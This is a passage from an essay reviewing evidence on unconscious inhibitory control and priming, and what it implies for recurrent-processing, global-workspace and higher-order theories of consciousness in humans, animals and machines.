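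Schmidt, Lee and Wolkersdorfer (2024), in *Functional dissociations versus post-hoc selection*, responded to an earlier version by saying that the group still tolerated post-hoc selection and had never voted on the practice itself. In one of their own experiments, people judged a masked stimulus and rated how visible it was. They were right on 59.0% of the trials with the lowest visibility rating, compared with 68.8% of all trials. An experimenter who kept only the low-rated trials would be studying stimuli that people could often identify, because even a fairly visible stimulus sometimes makes a weak impression.

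Schmidt and colleagues also object to collecting every measure on the same trial. When they asked people to respond to the target, identify the hidden stimulus and rate its visibility on every trial, responses to the target took 160 ms longer and the pattern of priming changed. They prefer to look for conditions in which priming grows while people's ability to identify the hidden stimulus declines. Awareness could not explain that pattern, so nobody would have to prove that awareness was zero. The pattern is hard to find, but metacontrast sometimes produces it as the SOA increases.

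### The best positive evidence

Sánchez-Fuenzalida, van Gaal and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence for unconscious priming using a Bayesian single-subject approach*, avoided many of these problems by testing six people intensively and excluding nobody. A small arrow appeared for 12.5 ms, followed by a larger arrow that masked it. In some blocks people indicated the larger arrow's direction as fast as they could, and in others they judged the small one's direction. After training, each person completed at least 3,360 trials of each task. The experimenters kept testing until they had strong evidence for or against an effect for most of the intervals between the two arrows' onsets (SOAs).

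At every SOA from 25 to 75 ms, all six people responded more slowly when the small arrow pointed the opposite way. For three of them, the evidence at one or more of these SOAs also favoured chance performance when they tried to judge the small arrow's direction.

To compare the two tasks directly, the experimenters converted response times into right and wrong answers. A response counted as right if it was faster than the person's median when the arrows matched, or slower when they did not. At the SOAs where the same three people's judgements were at chance, their response times carried more information about the small arrow than their judgements did. This is evidence of unconscious priming if the judgement task was at least as sensitive as the response-time task.

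The experiment also shows how much performance on an awareness test can depend on practice. In the first session, with little training, the evidence leaned towards chance performance at the three shortest SOAs. After training, the six people as a group beat chance at every SOA. The participants in the stop-signal study had only 192 forced-choice trials, so they too might have done better with more practice.

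The small arrow was not wholly invisible either. In the first session, people noticed it on roughly 50% to 90% of trials, depending on the SOA, so some of them detected the arrow but not its direction. The arrow also prompted a response, whereas a stop signal has to counteract one. The experiment is good evidence that unseen information can influence action, but it did not test whether such information can trigger inhibition.

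## Does a sophisticated ability show that a process is conscious?

Van Gaal and Lamme wrote their 2012 review before most of this criticism appeared, and their conclusion reaches well beyond stop signals. In the abstract of *Unconscious high-level information processing*, they argue roughly as follows:

1. Unseen stimuli can activate the prefrontal cortex.
2. This activation goes together with effects on behaviour that are typical of cognitive control, such as holding back a response.
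3. If the activation comes from feedforward processing alone, it produces no conscious sensation.
4. So neither activity in the prefrontal cortex nor the control it supports is enough to make a process conscious.

Lamme and van Gaal go further and conclude that consciousness is independent of particular brain areas and the functions those areas support, which needs more evidence. Petrol is not enough to make a car move, since the battery may be flat, but the car's movement still depends on petrol. Showing independence would also require cases of consciousness without prefrontal involvement, which experiments on unseen stop signals cannot provide.

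They also claim that conscious sensations arise only when brain areas engage in recurrent processing. Someone could accept all four steps and still reject this claim. Stephen Fleming, for example, defends higher-order theories, on which a state is conscious only if the brain also monitors or represents that state. He thinks unmonitored information might spread widely through the brain and guide control without the person being conscious of it. Fleming, Lamme and Dehaene publicly debated their theories in 2022, and *Unpacking the complexities of consciousness* (Mudrik, Boly and colleagues, 2025) gives each side's account.

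### Part of a function

Masked stop signals slowed people down but almost never stopped them, and people did not become more cautious after failing to obey one. If inhibitory control means stopping, and adjusting after a failure to stop, the experiments showed only part of it happening unconsciously.

Van Gaal and Lamme could reply that a process may be the same one even when it runs too weakly to finish. The N2 is similar after masked and visible signals, which supports this reply. It is a good reply about the mechanism, but it does not show that people can stop unconsciously in the way they can when they see the signal.

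The participants had also learned the rules consciously. According to the abstract, unconscious prefrontal activation depends on the task, people's strategy and where they direct their attention. So the unseen signal may have worked only because participants had already consciously prepared to respond to it. But adopting a rule is different from applying it. If applying the rule required awareness of the signal, a masked signal should have had no effect, however carefully people had prepared. The experiments therefore bear on whether people can apply a rule unconsciously, but leave open whether they can adopt one that way.

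### The workspace reply

Dehaene says global workspace theory predicts deep unconscious processing, provided the processing runs along specialised and automatic routes. To become conscious, information must trigger what he calls ignition, a sudden surge of activity that spreads through the workspace and lasts at least 100 to 200 ms. If the firing fades before ignition, the information stays unconscious. Dehaene also says it is a common error to equate the workspace with the prefrontal cortex, since workspace neurons lie in parietal areas too.

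The 2011 EEG recordings fit this account, since the P3 difference lasted much longer after a visible STOP than after a masked one. The comparison is rough, because even when two differences last equally long, the smaller one is detectable above the noise for less time.

But the reply creates a problem, because Dehaene and Naccache had ruled out this kind of top-down control by unconscious stimuli. If masked stop signals do inhibit responses, workspace theorists have to say that stopping had become automatic. Hundreds of practice trials make this believable, but the theorists need a way to identify an automatic process without relying on the fact that it happens unconsciously. Otherwise no experiment of this kind could count against their theory. Wokke and colleagues came closest to a test by changing the meaning of the masked shapes from trial to trial.

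Other evidence links the prefrontal cortex to awareness. Pieter Roelfsema's team recorded from monkeys that reported whether they had seen a barely visible dot. Visual areas responded strongly whether or not the monkeys reported it. Prefrontal cells showed ignition only when the monkeys reported a dot, including on false alarms, when there was none. Dehaene takes this as support for his theory. Lamme suspects that much of the frontal activity in such experiments reflects the report rather than the experience. The false alarms fit his reading equally well, because a false alarm is also a report. But Kapoor and colleagues could read conscious contents from the prefrontal cortex of animals that did not have to report what they saw. The prefrontal cortex may therefore be necessary for consciousness even if activity there is not sufficient.

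### Experience without report

Lamme classifies visual processing by how far a signal travels and whether the processing is recurrent:

| | Feedforward only | Recurrent |
|---|---|---|
| Mainly visual areas | Unconscious detection of features | Experience that people may be unable to report |
| Reaching frontal areas | Unconscious cognitive control | Experience that people can report |

Other theorists doubt that anyone has experiences they cannot report. At the debate the speakers discussed inattentional blindness, in which people fail to notice something in plain view because they are attending to something else. Lamme thinks people still experience the thing they fail to notice, Dehaene and Fleming think they do not, and the neuroscientist Melanie Boly thinks they may experience its simple features without recognising what it is. Lamme said the dispute had become almost a matter of taste.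 He compares overruling common intuitions about experience to quantum physics overruling intuitions about matter. Fleming objects that intuitions about experience are part of what a theory of consciousness has to explain, so a theory that discards them may no longer be about consciousness.

Lamme's position also makes it harder to establish that a masked stimulus was unseen. If people can experience something without being able to report it, their failure to report the word STOP doesn't show that they didn't experience it. They may have seen it briefly and forgotten it before they could answer. Lamme can point out that masks suppress recurrent processing, so on his theory there was no experience. But then he has used the theory to classify the word as unseen, so he can't also count the result as support for the theory.

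A better reply is that both sides already count the word as unseen, each by its own standard. They can therefore agree that control is not enough for consciousness without first agreeing on what consciousness is. They cannot settle the claim about recurrence this way, because settling it requires cases in which recurrent processing and report do not occur together.

A 2017 experiment by Johannes Fahrenfort and colleagues used Kanizsa figures, in which notched discs make people see a shape whose edges are not there. In one condition a mask hid the figure. In another, people often missed it because it came too soon after an earlier target, an effect called the attentional blink. In both conditions, activity in the visual cortex showed whether the discs had high or low contrast. Masking disrupted the signal for the illusory shape, but the attentional blink did not. Lamme concludes that the brain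 can integrate a shape without attention, and he takes this integration as a mark of experience. A workspace theorist can accept the same recordings and say that the brain integrated the shape unconsciously.

### Was the activation feedforward?

The review's claim covers only activation produced by feedforward processing alone, and it is unclear whether the stop signals met this condition. Lamme says the feedforward sweep may reach frontal motor areas at about 200 ms, and that areas of the visual cortex begin to exchange signals around the same time. In the 2008 experiment, the frontal difference began 309 ms after the ring appeared. Van Gaal's thesis also reported greater synchrony between prefrontal and occipital rhythms after unconscious errors. This synchrony suggests an exchange, but one area driving the other could also produce it. If unseen signals set off an exchange between the front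 and back of the brain, recurrent processing is not enough for consciousness either, or only some kinds of it are.

The late difference is probably best explained by the visible ring that also appeared in every trial of the 2008 study. The masked circle could have reached the frontal cortex in the first sweep and changed how that region later processed the ring. This is plausible, but it makes "feedforward only" an interpretation of the recordings rather than a direct finding.

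In their abstract, van Gaal and Lamme draw separate support for recurrence from sleep, anaesthesia and the vegetative state, in which patients have periods of wakefulness but show no sign of awareness. They write that a person's state of consciousness is closely related to how much recurrent interaction remains. Lamme's own recordings from monkeys fit this. He found recurrent processing when the animals were awake but not under anaesthesia, even though cells still responded to particular features.

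In people, researchers can stimulate the cortex with a magnetic pulse and record the response with EEG. Mudrik and colleagues report that the response is complex during wakefulness but short, local and stereotyped in deep sleep. It is also complex in dreaming sleep and under the anaesthetic ketamine, when people can be conscious but unresponsive. This evidence is useful because it does not depend on anyone reporting at the time. But it also fits workspace theory, and sleep and anaesthesia change much in the brain besides recurrence. Supporters of recurrent processing theory have also done little work of this kind. In a database of 503 consciousness experiments, 97% of those bearing on that theory concerned what people were conscious of, not whether they were conscious at all.

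### If the inhibition effects are weak

The go/no-go meta-analysis does not rule out that the true delay after a masked no-go signal is zero. If it is zero, the argument about function would have to rely more on other abilities. Blindsight and preparing a hand response to a masked number are real effects, but most people would not call them sophisticated. Unconscious working memory is a better example, and the replication in 19 laboratories supports it, though the effect was small.

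The argument about the prefrontal cortex depends less on behaviour, since a stimulus could activate that region without slowing anyone down. But it does depend on the stimulus being unseen, so the slightly above-chance scores in the 2011 study weaken it.

### What conscious vision is for

Lamme nevertheless proposed in 2015 that conscious vision lets the brain solve visual problems it could not solve otherwise. The visual system has dedicated cells for things encountered often, during evolution or in a person's life, and the feedforward sweep is enough to detect these. A camouflaged animal in a forest is harder to detect because it may stand out only through slight differences in texture or movement. To find it, the brain has to combine signals from many cells in a way that no single module can. Lamme thinks experience comes with this kind of interaction.

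Lamme gives face recognition as an example. Some cells in a monkey's visual cortex distinguish faces from other objects from their first impulses. About 50 ms later they begin to distinguish expressions and viewpoints, and they take even longer to identify a face from any angle. By then they are exchanging signals with other areas. On Lamme's account, distinguishing faces from other objects can be unconscious, while recognizing whose face it is and its expression is closely tied to consciousness.

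One objection is that people consciously see very simple things, such as a black line on a white page, which single cells can detect almost at once. Lamme replies that different visual areas represent the line at different scales, and the brain has to combine these representations to produce a precise image with a colour, a depth and a background. This may be right, but it makes the proposal harder to test, because almost any visible stimulus would then require some integration. Lamme also doesn't seem to think that every kind of integration needs consciousness. He co-wrote another 2015 paper, with Keizer and Hommel, called *Consciousness is not necessary for visual feature binding*.

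Lamme's proposal is close to the view of Dehaene and Naccache, who also held that the brain needs consciousness for tasks for which it has no ready-made pathway. They still disagree about whether the exchange of signals within the visual areas is enough for consciousness. The proposal also qualifies the review's statement that consciousness is independent of function. If consciousness helps people solve unfamiliar visual problems, then solving one is some evidence of consciousness, even though responding to a practised stop signal may not be.

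### Insufficient is not the same as irrelevant

An ability can fail to prove consciousness and still make it more likely. Take an invented set of 1,000 cases, of which 200 are conscious and 800 are not, so that the probability of consciousness starts at 20%. Suppose that 90% of the conscious cases have some ability, and 10% of the unconscious ones do. That makes 180 conscious cases with the ability and 80 unconscious ones:

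180 / (180 + 80) ≈ 69%

Finding the ability raises the probability from 20% to 69%, although 80 unconscious cases have it too. Now suppose researchers discover that 60% of unconscious cases have the ability, or 480 of them:

180 / (180 + 480) ≈ 27%

The ability now provides almost no evidence that a process is conscious, because it has become much more common among unconscious processes while remaining as common among conscious ones.

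Experiments with masked stimuli help show how common an ability is without consciousness. Whether they weaken the ability as evidence of consciousness depends on how it is described. In the Amsterdam experiments, people responded slightly more slowly after a stop signal even when they could not see it, which is a reason to give that slowing less weight. The experiments give little reason to discount the ability to stop about half the time when told to, because people did that only when they could see the signal.

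### Animals and machines

With animals, the question is usually whether they are conscious at all. Masking experiments are an imperfect guide to this, because the people in them were awake and conscious of nearly everything except the masked signal. The experiments show that a conscious person can do something without being aware of the signal, but not how often a creature with no consciousness could do it.

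In *Behavioural and Neural Evidence for Conscious Sensation in Animals* (2022), Lamme observes that evidence of animal cognition is mounting and asks whether conscious sensation accompanies it. He starts from the contrast people know from their own experience, between being awake and asleep or between seeing something and not seeing it, each with its own pattern of brain activity. Elsewhere he has suggested that even insects could have the basic mechanism of experience, with the content depending on the animal's senses and brain. In the 2022 paper's subtitle, he asks whether the evidence leads inescapably to "biopsychism", the view that all living things are conscious.

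Evidence from inside the brain still depends on how we interpret behaviour. Crump and Birch (2022), in *Animal Consciousness*, examine a study in which crows' brain activity differed depending on whether they reported a stimulus as seen or unseen. We can draw conclusions about consciousness from that activity only if we assume that the crows' learned response reports an experience. Crump and Birch also discuss a study of macaques whose behaviour closely resembled the different patterns that people show with conscious and unconscious perception. Such a match is more informative than a single ability, because in people the two patterns differ according to whether they saw the stimulus. Dung (2022), in *Assessing tests of animal consciousness*, asks more generally which behaviours are strong, weak or negligible evidence of consciousness. In the invented example, this means asking how much more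 common a behaviour is with consciousness than without it.

Lamme also touches on machines in *Challenges for theories of consciousness* (2018), where he notes that many theories seem to imply that even lifeless objects have experiences, and asks whether some missing ingredient would set a lower limit on which "beings or devices" do. Other researchers have done most of the work on what such theories mean for AI. In 2023 Patrick Butlin, Robert Long and colleagues proposed a list of indicators drawn from several theories, which they updated in 2025. They look at how a system is built and processes information rather than how it behaves, because developers can train an AI system to mimic human behaviour even if it works very differently from a person. One indicator, taken from Lamme's theory, is recurrence in the parts of the system that process its input.

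Researchers disagree about whether any such list could be enough. Dehaene thinks a machine could in principle have the architecture that underlies conscious processing. Anil Seth, a neuroscientist who argued in 2025 that intelligence can exist without consciousness, takes seriously the possibility that only living things are conscious, though he admits that nobody can yet test this. Lamme describes his theory as functionalist, meaning that what a process does matters more than what it is made of, and says that recurrent interactions happen to perform the relevant functions in most brains. If a machine integrated what it saw just as well without recurrence, he would therefore have to decide whether the integration or the recurrence was what mattered.
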